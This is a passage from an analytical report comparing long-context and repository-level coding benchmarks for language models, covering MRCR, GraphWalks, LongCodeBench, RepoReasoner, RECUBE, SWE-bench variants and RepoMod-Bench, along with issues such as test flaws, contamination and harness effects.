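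Chroma's more basic objection is that a longer GraphWalks input contains a bigger graph. The model has more links to check and often more nodes to find, so the task gets harder. The drop from 61.5 to 41.2 combines this added difficulty with any effect of length, so it is a poor measure of length alone. It may still be the right measure of whether a model can trace dependencies through a large project by reading it, since larger projects have more dependencies.

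GraphWalks scores from different developers should also be compared with care. Anthropic found that the published scoring gave zero to a model that correctly returned nothing when no node qualified. It also found the wording of the breadth-first task ambiguous, since some models returned every node up to the requested depth and others only the nodes at that depth. Anthropic corrected both problems for its own runs. OpenAI's launch results for Astra include no GraphWalks score, so the company's strongest published evidence on long inputs covers only retrieval.

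An older company test shows how much these scores depend on training. Magic, the startup with the 100-million-token window, trained its model on random strings and then had it follow chains of them, each string pointing to the next. *100M Token Context Windows* reports perfect recall for chains of up to six links at up to 32 million tokens, and 85% to 95% at 100 million. The result shows that a model can learn to follow chains across very long contexts when the links all look alike. Links in a real project take many forms, such as an import, an override in a configuration file or a remark in a chat.

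A coding agent can also solve GraphWalks more easily by writing a short script that reads the list of links and returns the exact answer, however long the list is. Tools already trace imports and function calls this way. The agent still has to read the text to find connections that no tool extracts, such as one between a scheduler's default and a colleague's warning.

### Whether the scores predict coding ability

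If MRCR measured something coding agents depend on, a large change in a model's score should show up in its coding results. Anthropic unintentionally tested this when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The figures come from All Things How.

| Test | Opus 4.6 (%) | Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, up to 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR v2, up to 1 million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |
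| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 87.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| BrowseComp | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | 91.3 | 89.1 |

In the two SWE-bench tests, an agent fixes problems in real software projects. Scores on both rose while the MRCR scores fell sharply. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test research across many sources.

The fall in MRCR scores from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 looks real. Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently and can need up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, which could lengthen a 256,000-token item to about 350,000. Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on these items, while Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on much longer inputs. Anthropic also removed the option of a fixed reasoning budget, but that can't explain much of the fall, because Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% without a fixed budget, compared with 78.3% with one.

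The split is more likely to arise because a coding agent can reopen a file when it needs the precise text, so it seldom has to do what MRCR tests. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is better at keeping notes in files and so needs less context at the start of a new task. Its launch page also quotes a customer who found that the model had "the most consistent long-context performance" of any it had tested on research tasks. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, but the customer was using the model as an agent, which may explain why its experience differed so much from the MRCR score.

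Astra, by contrast, gained 22.5 points on MRCR over its predecessor Sol but only 1.4 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. OpenAI's other results make it harder to conclude from these two gains that better use of long inputs does almost nothing for coding.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 | 22.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
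| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 1.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 60.6 | 64.5 | 3.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5 | 53.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 42.7 | 63.9 | 21.2 |

DeepSWE is a poor choice for this comparison because current models score about the same on it. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 67% and 75%. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash is only 0.3 points behind Astra on DeepSWE, but almost 39 points behind it on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line.

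Astra's large gains on Terminal-Bench and database migration don't show that better use of long inputs caused them. Astra also improved greatly at analysing compiled programs and at scientific work, so it may simply be a better model in many ways. On FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave it extra instructions on writing clean changes. To isolate the effect of better long-input use, researchers would need to compare models that differ in little else.

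Subquadratic's experience comes closer to this. Among training versions of a single model, the best MRCR scores did not reliably go with the best reasoning about repositories, which agrees with the Opus 4.7 case. Together, these cases suggest that an agent with search tools can code well despite a low MRCR score, and that a high score doesn't guarantee strong coding. MRCR may still matter for work that depends on exact recall from a long session. Astra scored 96.3%, but OpenAI released it with a way to keep notes and search earlier context windows, so that it would depend less on compaction. This suggests that OpenAI did not treat the window as enough for long coding sessions.

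The model Fern could offer a sharper test, because its developer, the startup Mirendil, built it for long agent sessions and large repositories. Mirendil (2026) says that the model holds up to 10 million tokens, enough for "days of an agent's work", but its announcement gives no test scores. A Chinese news report on the October launch, *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), adds that the company had used RULER for a basic check and would publish full long-context results later. The first version, Fern 0.1, was not yet open to users. Mirendil argues that a larger window lets a model read documents, code and past sessions directly and rely less on retrieval tools. Testing this claim would require coding scores for the same model with and without the long input.

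### Effective length at a 90% standard

Whether a model's effective context length falls far short of its advertised window depends on the task and on the standard. On MRCR with eight needles, a standard of 90% gives very different answers for models that all accept about a million tokens:

- GPT-6 Astra meets it up to a million tokens.
- GPT-5.6 Sol meets it up to 512,000, with 91.5%, and misses it beyond that.
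- Claude Opus 4.6 meets it up to 256,000 and misses it in the longest range.
- Claude Opus 4.7 already misses it between 128,000 and 256,000, so its effective length is at most about a quarter of its window.

If the standard were 75% instead of 90%, Opus 4.6 would meet it at the full million tokens, but the longest context at which Opus 4.7 meets it would not change. On GraphWalks at 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 meets the 90% standard for finding parent nodes but falls nearly 30 points short on breadth-first search.

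The gap in picking out one of several near-identical items seems to depend on how a model is developed. By its own figures, OpenAI nearly closed the gap at a million tokens from one model to the next. Opus 4.7 lost the ability its predecessor had, even though it improved in other ways. Published scores for reasoning across many linked facts are lower and come from older models, and developers don't always report new ones at launch. The results that Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* reprints for Muse Ember, a small model Meta released in November 2026, include neither MRCR nor GraphWalks. They do include a test of professional work over long documents, on which three small models scored within about two points of each other, with a top score of 22.8. These scores don't separate the effect of document length from the difficulty of the work.

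Beyond a million tokens, the public evidence consists largely of companies' own tests of finding planted strings. Meta advertises a 10-million-token context for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central reports that the model's recall declines past one million in independent tests, which it doesn't name. Subquadratic's score for finding a single statement at 12 million tokens was 92.1% in a SoylentNews article and 98% in the company's later technical report. Neither score covers near-copies or linked facts at that length. Refiant already offers a 10-million-token model and says its prototype can process 100 million. According to TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026), the company is still exploring how to benchmark the prototype.

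## Tests with whole codebases in the input

Inputs with a planted sentence or a list of random links are easy to control but only loosely resemble a repository, so several research groups have tested models on real or realistic projects of different sizes. Results differ on how much length matters, but they show more consistently that models make many mistakes about code even when the input is short and contains everything relevant.

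### LongCodeBench

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests built from issues on GitHub, where users of a software project post questions and bug reports. Both tests cover six ranges of input length, from 32,000 to 1 million tokens.

LongCodeQA has 443 multiple-choice questions about how a project's code works. The model receives the whole repository, with the files in alphabetical order, and picks one of four answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions from issue discussions and then tried to answer them without seeing any code. The team removed the questions GPT-4 got right. In the end, about 4% of the issues yielded a usable question.

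LongSWE-Bench has 600 bugs, 100 in each range of input length. The model receives the bug report, the files the real fix changed and enough random files from the same repository to reach the intended length. It has one attempt to write a patch (a file listing the lines to change) and can't search or run anything. The patch counts only if it passes all the project's unit tests (small programs that check how the code behaves) for that bug.

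| Model | Test | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions (%) | 65.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 66.6 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bugs (%) | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions (%) | 75.2 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bugs (%) | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Questions (%) | 72.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
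| GPT-4.1 | Bugs (%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29% to 3% is much too large to be chance, but length may not explain all of it. Each range uses bugs from different repositories (the counts for the six ranges add up to the total of 61, so none appears twice), and the bugs in larger projects may be harder. It is also unclear how the longest inputs fit in the model's window. Rando and colleagues list the window as 256,000 tokens, but a later study found that inputs in the longest range exceeded the limit of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't affect the fall from 29% to 15% by 128,000 tokens.

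Gemini 2.5 Pro's bug-fixing rate did not fall until inputs exceeded 256,000 tokens, when it halved from 24% to 12%. With 100 bugs per length range, that drop is unlikely to be chance, though the further drop to 7% could be. GPT-4.1 had the best scores on the questions but fixed almost no bugs at any length, so length can't be its main problem. Rando and colleagues suggest that developers are specialising their models. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 often wrote patches in an invalid format, which would count as failures even if the model had understood the bug.

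Most models' scores on the questions changed little with length, although Qwen2.5 fell from 70.2% to 40.0% between the two longest ranges. Some ranges have only about 50 questions, so their scores have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. All ten models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the 3% result comes from a model several generations old. Current models could do much better or fail at different lengths.

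### The same questions without answer options

There are newer results for the questions, but not for the bugs. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on part of LongCodeQA. They asked each question once with its four options shuffled and once with no options, and had another model judge the open-ended answers.

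At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% with the four answer options and 42.5% without them. Guessing explains little of the gap, because a model that knew 74% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80.5% with the options and should still score 74% without them. The options probably help by showing what kind of answer is expected, or by giving the model phrases to match against the code. The judge may also have rejected some reasonable answers that differed from the expected one. Still, the lower score is closer to ordinary use, because an engineer who asks why a run behaves oddly has no list of four explanations to choose from.

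Maharaj and colleagues also wrote new questions about Java and COBOL code. The Java set has the same 114 questions at every input length, which makes it useful for studying the effect of length. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, in percent, on the Java questions and on those about the public COBOL code that prices hospital services for Medicare, the US health insurance programme.

| Code | Options | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
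|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | 77.0 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 76.6 | – |
| Python | No | 53.1 | 46.1 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 44.7 | – |
| Java | Yes | 78.1 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Java | No | 64.0 | 57.9 | 73.7 | 61.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 |
| COBOL | Yes | 98.4 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
| COBOL | No | 62.3 | 70.4 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 32.0 | – |

Length seems to make almost no difference when the questions come with answer options. Without options, the COBOL score falls from 71.4% to 32.0% between the last two lengths, and the score of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash drops similarly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide a loss from length. But the loss isn't universal. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 71.9% of the Java questions without options at 32,000 tokens and 69.3% at a million.

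The team also tested whether it mattered if the relevant code was at the start, middle or end of the input. Several models did better when it was near the end, especially on COBOL. At 64,000 tokens and without answer options, Granite-4-8B, a small IBM model, scored 15.6% with the code at the start, 35.6% in the middle and 62.2% at the end. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its prose tests, so this may be a weakness of particular models on unfamiliar languages. For such a model, even the alphabetical order of the files could affect the answer.

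### Handing over the right code

A model with an oracle context doesn't have to search, so its remaining failures usually come from faulty reasoning about the code. An oracle context containing only the files changed by a bug fix, as in LongSWE-Bench, may be incomplete, because the fix can depend on code it doesn't change. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built the oracle context by running each project's unit tests and recording every file whose code ran. This method suits questions about what a program does when it runs, but it would miss a design document or a colleague's warning.

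In their main task, a model has to predict the expected value missing from a unit test. One test, from the climate modelling library climlab, creates a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks the shape of its temperature data. The answer is (90, 180, 1), but nothing in the test reveals the final 1. To find it, the model has to follow the call into other files that build the surface and the data field.

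Wang and colleagues gave seven models about 10,000 tokens of oracle context. They compared this with 10,000 and 30,000 tokens chosen by BM25, a standard method that ranks files by the words they share with the test. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Oracle, 10K | Retrieved, 10K | Retrieved, 30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.6 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
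| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

Even the best model, DeepSeek-R1, failed on 30.9% of the tasks when it had the right code. Its failure rate rose by another 10.6 points when it had to rely on retrieved files, so better retrieval could fix at most about a quarter of those failures. Tripling the retrieved text changed scores by between −2.6 and +4.3 points. The longer input contained more useful and more irrelevant code, so the small net change doesn't show that the irrelevant code was harmless.

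These results may not apply to the strongest current models. Three of the seven models have only 14 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning mode off, and all seven predate 2026. No input exceeded 30,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 solved 80.3% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so many of its failures came from unreliable reasoning on tasks it could sometimes solve.

Some failures were formatting mistakes rather than reasoning errors. The test requires an exact match, and one model wrote abc where the answer was the text string 'abc'. Such mistakes made up 35.3% of the errors for Qwen-2.5-14B but 5.2% for the version trained on code. Wrong values made up at least half of the errors for every model.

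In a second task, models had to list all the files that run during a test. Most of the files they named were correct, but they left many out. Under the noisy conditions, models were shown only some of the files that ran. But they also left files out when every file in the input was relevant. Listing every file shown would then have been the best answer, yet DeepSeek-R1 named only 36% of the files that ran. An engineer who asked such a model what a change might break would get a mostly correct list that left out many of the affected files.

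### One value through four modules

A model can have every relevant line in its input and still answer wrongly. Suppose, for example, that four short modules contribute to the number of warmup steps in a training run.

1. `config.py` sets the length of the run to 100,000 batches and the warmup to 2% of the run.
2. `launch.py` divides the number of batches by 4, because the optimizer updates the weights only once every four batches. That leaves 25,000 steps.
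3. `schedule.py` takes 2% of 25,000, which is 500, and raises any result below 800 to 800.
4. `trainer.py` halves the warmup if the run starts from a checkpoint, which this one does.

The correct answer is 400. A model that overlooks one module gets a different and equally plausible number.

| Overlooked module | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `launch.py` | 2% of 100,000 = 2,000, then halved | 1,000 |
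| `schedule.py`'s minimum | 2% of 25,000 = 500, then halved | 250 |
| `trainer.py` | 500 raised to 800 | 800 |

The four modules could total a few hundred tokens, so a longer context window would not help. The model could quote the line in `trainer.py` correctly and then leave it out of the calculation. If it applied each of the four steps correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the right answer 81% of the time. Small improvements in reasoning could make a large difference to tasks that combine many facts. With 20 steps, 95% reliability per step would give the right answer only 36% of the time, while 99% would give it 82% of the time.

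Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, found errors of this kind in real projects. Their benchmark, RepoReason, also hides values in unit tests, and has 2,492 tasks from seven Python libraries. The model works as an agent that can search and read the repository but can't run code. In one task, the agent had to list the paths through a network that use at most two links. It reconstructed the network and traced the paths correctly, but then ignored the limit and returned paths with three and four links. In another, it accounted for a function's default value but not for the function sorting its input before grouping it.

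| Model | All tasks (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 61.0 | 74.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9 | 75.9 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6 | 61.4 | 35.5 |

(GPT-5.2 also sorted the tasks by difficulty, so those labels weren't independent of the models tested.)

To see what made tasks hard, Li and colleagues measured how much code affected each answer, how many steps the program took to reach it and how many separate inputs it combined. Accuracy fell as each measure rose. The number of inputs had the strongest relationship with accuracy and was the only measure that remained statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the other two. On tasks with more than 20 inputs, most models scored below 40%.

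Even so, the number of inputs predicts individual results poorly. Its strongest correlation with accuracy, −0.234 for GPT-5.2, accounts for only about 5% of the variation, although correlations with right-or-wrong outcomes tend to be low. The library's subject may matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 82.8% of the tasks from toolz, a library of general programming helpers, and 51.1% of those from SymPy, a symbolic algebra library.

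Li and colleagues also report that accuracy falls sharply when more than 600 lines of code are relevant to the answer. At 8 to 20 tokens a line, that is only 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, a small fraction of any current model's context window. Some failures may come from searching, because the agent had to find the code itself. In the two worked cases, however, the agent failed to combine information it had already found.

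Familiar code made the tasks easier. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% after Li and colleagues changed the names, comments and inputs. Scores on RepoReasoner also fell when Wang and colleagues rewrote its tests, by 4.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Their rewriting tool had instructions to make the tests more complex, so harder problems may explain part of this drop. Models may do worse on a company's private training code than on the public libraries in these benchmarks, because they can't have memorised the private code.

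Neither benchmark lets the model run the code and print the value, as an engineer normally would. In the warmup example, a one-line command would return 400. The tests are therefore useful for measuring reasoning, but they understate what coding agents can do. They are most relevant where running the code is slow or expensive, as when a setting takes effect only after days of training on thousands of processors.

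### Rebuilding a missing file

In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) set a broader task than predicting one value. They tested whether models can use a repository to write code that fits into it. They took 366 Python files from 20 popular projects, most of them related to language models, and removed the import statements and the contents of every function, leaving the function names and any existing descriptions. The model had to rebuild each file from the rest of the code and its documentation, in inputs of up to 111,000 tokens.

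With all this material in its input, GPT-5 produced a file that passed every test in 37.6% of cases. On average, its files passed 60.4% of their tests. It did better on tests of a file's internal logic, where 45.7% of files passed every test, than on tests of how other files use it, where 35.4% did. This again suggests that connections between files are particularly difficult. A perfect score may be impossible, though, because other files can show how a function is used without revealing everything it did.

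Hong and colleagues also made longer inputs for 138 of the files by adding other parts of the same projects. The average input rose from 71,000 to 146,000 tokens, and the longest reached 338,000. Because the file to rebuild stayed the same, this comparison shows the effect of length better than LongSWE-Bench does, which used different bugs in each length range. With the longer inputs, GPT-5 Mini's average share of tests passed rose by 1.0 point and Qwen3-Coder 30B's by 1.1.

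Devstral Small, by contrast, fell from about 29.9% to 13.7%. Its context window holds 131,000 tokens, and 39% of the larger inputs didn't fit. If those inputs were of average difficulty, the overflow alone would have reduced its score to about 18%, which is most of the drop. A larger window would prevent that part of the drop. The remaining 4 or 5 points could reflect difficulty using long inputs.

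RECUBE added code from related parts of the project, which may have contained useful examples, whereas LongSWE-Bench padded its inputs with random files. The two tests also used different models. RECUBE shows that extra code doesn't always reduce performance, at least up to a few hundred thousand tokens, but longer or less relevant input might still reduce it.

Hong and colleagues compared full input with an agent that explored the files through ordinary commands, using three models. The agent helped Devstral Small, made almost no difference for Qwen3-Coder and did slightly worse than full input for GPT-5 Mini, at 31.2% compared with 33.4%. When they gave the agent a tool showing which files call the missing code, GPT-5 Mini's score rose to 38.8%, slightly above the larger GPT-5 with full input. GPT-5 Mini already had all the same code with full input, so the gain probably came from directing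 its attention to the code that mattered.

### Flat scores in LoCoBench-Agent

*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result on project size. It turns LoCoBench, an earlier benchmark that gave models all the code at once, into 8,000 tasks for agents, including fixing bugs, adding features and reviewing security. The paper describes the projects as ranging from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. Across four size levels, the six models' comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75, and some models did slightly better on the largest projects.

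But in 90% of the evaluations, the agent started with only the project's introductory file, a list of file names and the names of the files where the program starts, rather than the whole codebase. It then searched for what it needed. Once the context window was 40% full, the harness began compressing files the agent hadn't used recently. This let GPT-4o work on projects far too large to fit in its window of 128,000 tokens. If the agents completed the tasks equally well at every project size, this would be good evidence that selective reading removes much of the problem of fitting a large codebase into the window.

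The scores can't show whether they did. None of the nine measures checks whether the finished code works. The comprehension score averages five of them, including one called execution success rate:

(tools used / tools available) × (successful tool calls / all tool calls)

An agent that tried all eight tools without an error would get a perfect score of 1 on this measure, even if its program crashed. Other measures reward consistent naming, valid imports and readable code. An agent could do well on all of these and still set the wrong number of warmup steps. Qiu and colleagues list passing tests among the success criteria for their tasks, but don't include test results in the reported scores.

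The projects also seem to be smaller than labeled. They range from about 2,000 to 41,000 lines, with a median of 5,800. At 8 to 20 tokens a line, the median project would have about 46,000 to 116,000 tokens, and the largest about 330,000 to 820,000. None would reach a million, and many would fit whole in the context windows of the models tested. An automated pipeline generated the projects, so they may have cleaner structure and documentation than a research repository that several teams have changed over the years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that clearer documentation may explain why some models did better on the largest projects.

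Every model scored low on one of the nine measures, with none above about 0.37. This measure tracked how consistently an agent referred back to earlier files, functions and variables during a long session. Models with 128,000-token windows did better on it than those with million-token windows. The harness compressed old material for all of them, so these results may reflect the summaries as much as the models. Still, a larger window did not keep the agents from losing track of their earlier work.

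## Repository benchmarks across model generations and repository sizes

Tests that put a whole codebase in the input mostly cover one generation of models. Other benchmarks have run long enough to show how quickly models are improving at changing real projects. A few break down their results by project size, but those results conflict. In one, agents that translated small projects almost perfectly failed at large ones, while in another, the best agents did as well in the largest repositories as in the rest.

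### SWE-bench

A SWE-bench task starts from a GitHub issue that a project's developers have already resolved. The benchmark's builders give the model the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix. In a machine learning library, the issue might be that a resumed training run ignores a new learning rate. The model writes a patch, and the builders run two groups of unit tests on it. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch counts only if it passes every test.

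When Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023, their best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Claude 2 read files picked by a search program and wrote its patch without running anything. Many of the tasks were also faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had people check a sample, and they flagged 38.3% for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, as Zeng, Liu and Lin note in *Multi-step SWE* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 of the better tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

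Most leading models scored above 70% on Verified by September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability. In an audit published in February 2026, the company found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores much above 84% may therefore be reproducing the original fixes from its training data, although some correct patches can pass the flawed tests.

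### SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a harder successor to SWE-bench from Scale, a company that builds data sets and evaluations for AI developers. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some of the code is private and belongs to startups. The rest is public but under licences such as the GPL, and Scale expects developers to avoid code under these licences when they choose training data. The fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

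GPT-5 had the highest score at launch, 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%. Both did worse on the private code, where GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the tasks and Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%. The gap fits the earlier finding that models reason better about code they have seen before, though the private projects may simply be harder.

Seven months later, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, and the best score reportedly reached 80.3% within eight months of the launch. OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken, but broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if GPT-5 had failed every broken task and Opus 4.7 had passed every one, GPT-5 would have solved a third of the sound tasks (23.3 / 70) and Opus 4.7 about half (34.3 / 70). Under less extreme assumptions, the improvement is larger. Memorised fixes are harder to rule out as an explanation, because Scale can't check what developers trained on.

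In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked SWE-bench Pro's official tests in another way, by having GPT-6 Astra judge 150 patches that GPT-5.6 Terra, a fast OpenAI model, had written for 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Of the 150 patches, 18.7% passed the official tests but Astra judged them incorrect, and 17.3% failed but Astra judged them correct, so more than a third of the tests' verdicts are in doubt. These disagreements nearly cancelled out, so the official pass rate of 54.7% was close to the 53.3% implied by Astra's judgements.

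On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the errors did not cancel out. 26.0% of Terra's patches passed the tests, but Astra judged only about 12% to be correct. Astra can also be wrong, so neither figure can be taken as the true rate. Still, the comparison suggests that a benchmark's average can be roughly right even when many patches are graded incorrectly. This matters for results by repository size, which are often based on only a few tasks.

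### How much harnesses contribute

Some of the gain since 2023 came from harnesses. Claude 2 had no tools, while later models worked as agents that could search the project and run its tests. Scale ran its 2025 models in one open harness, SWE-Agent, whereas developers choose the harness for the scores they publish.

Three studies ran the same model in several harnesses, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed et al., 2026) tested agents on translating whole projects into another programming language. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used changes that span several repositories. Lu and colleagues used CropChat, a benchmark they built from records of developers working with coding agents.

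| Benchmark | Model | Best harness (%) | Worst harness (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoMod-Bench | GPT-5.2 | OpenCode, 43.0 | Codex, 30.4 | 12.6 |
| RepoMod-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code, 48.2 | OpenCode, 42.0 | 6.2 |
| WideSWE | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, 42.5 | Claude Code, 32.5 | 10.0 |
| CropChat | Kimi K3 | Codex, 39.3 | Pi, 30.9 | 8.4 |
| CropChat | GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, 25.2 | Pi, 24.1 | 1.1 |

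No harness was best with every model. OpenAI's Codex did worse than the open harness OpenCode with OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, but gave the best result with Kimi K3, another company's model. Speed may explain some of the difference, since Kimi K3 ran out of time in 12.7% of its attempts in the Pi harness and 6.1% in Codex.

These gaps are large enough to change which model ranks first. They are much smaller than the 41-point rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, so better models probably account for most of that rise. Running the 2026 models in Scale's 2025 harness would test this more directly.

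### Where the leading models stand

Newer benchmarks try to avoid the weaknesses of SWE-bench. For DeepSWE, software engineers write new tasks and tests from scratch, so there is no published fix for a model to memorise. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, combines tests with a review of whether the code is easy to maintain and follows the project's standards. OpenAI published these scores in September 2026:

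| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 1.1 Main (%) | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 53.4 | 63.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9 | 53.5 | 64.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | 50.9 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8 | 43.6 | 56.3 |

The top models have nearly equal scores, and a newer version isn't always better, since Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 in all three columns. These results don't show the rapid rise seen on SWE-bench Pro, but they cover only a few months of releases.

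OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. The benchmark's version changed between the two launches, so these results can't be added to the table.

Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a test called Codebase QnA, in which the agent answers questions about code without changing it. The test has 124 tasks from 11 repositories in four programming languages. One question concerns a mail server that keeps trying to reach an unresponsive destination. The agent has to work out the exact sequence of connection attempts, how long each takes to time out, and which log entries distinguish a retry from the final failure. It has to run the server and follow what happens across several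 files, because reading the code isn't enough.

In the launch results, the top models passed about 30% of these tasks, and an answer had to meet every item on the grading list to pass. In July 2026 Scale Labs raised the limit on an agent's steps from 250 to 500 for newer models. Comparisons with older models therefore reflect both better reasoning and the higher step limit.

### Translating a whole project

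RepoMod-Bench has 21 open-source projects, from a 14-line web service to a calculator program with 211,000 lines. The agent gets a project's complete source code and an empty folder, and has four hours to write an equivalent program in another language. Li and colleagues then run hidden tests through the program's command line or web interface, so the same tests work whatever language the agent used. The score is the share of tests passed.

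Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each tested in two harnesses, had average pass rates of 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for medium projects and 15.3% for projects of 50,000 lines or more.

| Lines of source code | Projects | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3 |
| 10,000 to 22,400 | 6 | 66.9 |
| 50,000 to 61,700 | 4 | 19.7 |
| 117,000 to 211,000 | 8 | 13.1 |

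Most of the drop in scores comes between about 20,000 and 50,000 lines. Projects two to four times as large as that scored only about 7 points lower. Individual projects' scores don't follow size closely either. The accounting program ledger has 50,000 lines and averaged 7.6%, while jq, a data-processing tool with 147,000 lines, averaged 26.9%.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents' difficulty keeping a coherent understanding of thousands of connected files. They point out that the agents could open files as needed and compress earlier work, so the size of the context window was not a hard limit. But the agents also stopped early, spending an average of 16 to 39 minutes per project, depending on the agent, out of the four hours allowed. Codex wrote 1,059 lines for the website generator hugo, which has 122,000 lines of source code. Agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of the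 52 or more commands in taskwarrior, a task manager.

An agent that writes a fifth of the commands and stops may have lost track of the project, or it may never have listed what the project contains. The second problem looks easier to fix, because a harness could make the agent list the commands at the start and keep the session running until each one is written. Li and colleagues did not test this.

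Other failures had little to do with size. One agent's translation of tokei, a program that counts lines of code, miscounted by one line and failed 96% of the tests as a result, while the other three agents scored between 87.2% and 100%. Translations of the security scanner gitleaks had trouble with differences between the text-matching rules of Go and Rust, and some scored below 6%.

The larger projects also differed from the smaller ones in ways other than size. Eight of the 12 projects with at least 50,000 lines were written in C or C++, compared with one of the nine smaller ones. The calculator requires symbolic algebra and the code formatter Prettier requires detailed rules for many languages, so both would be difficult even if they were short. A better test of the effect of size would have agents translate small and large parts of the same project.

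### Finding the relevant path in a large repository

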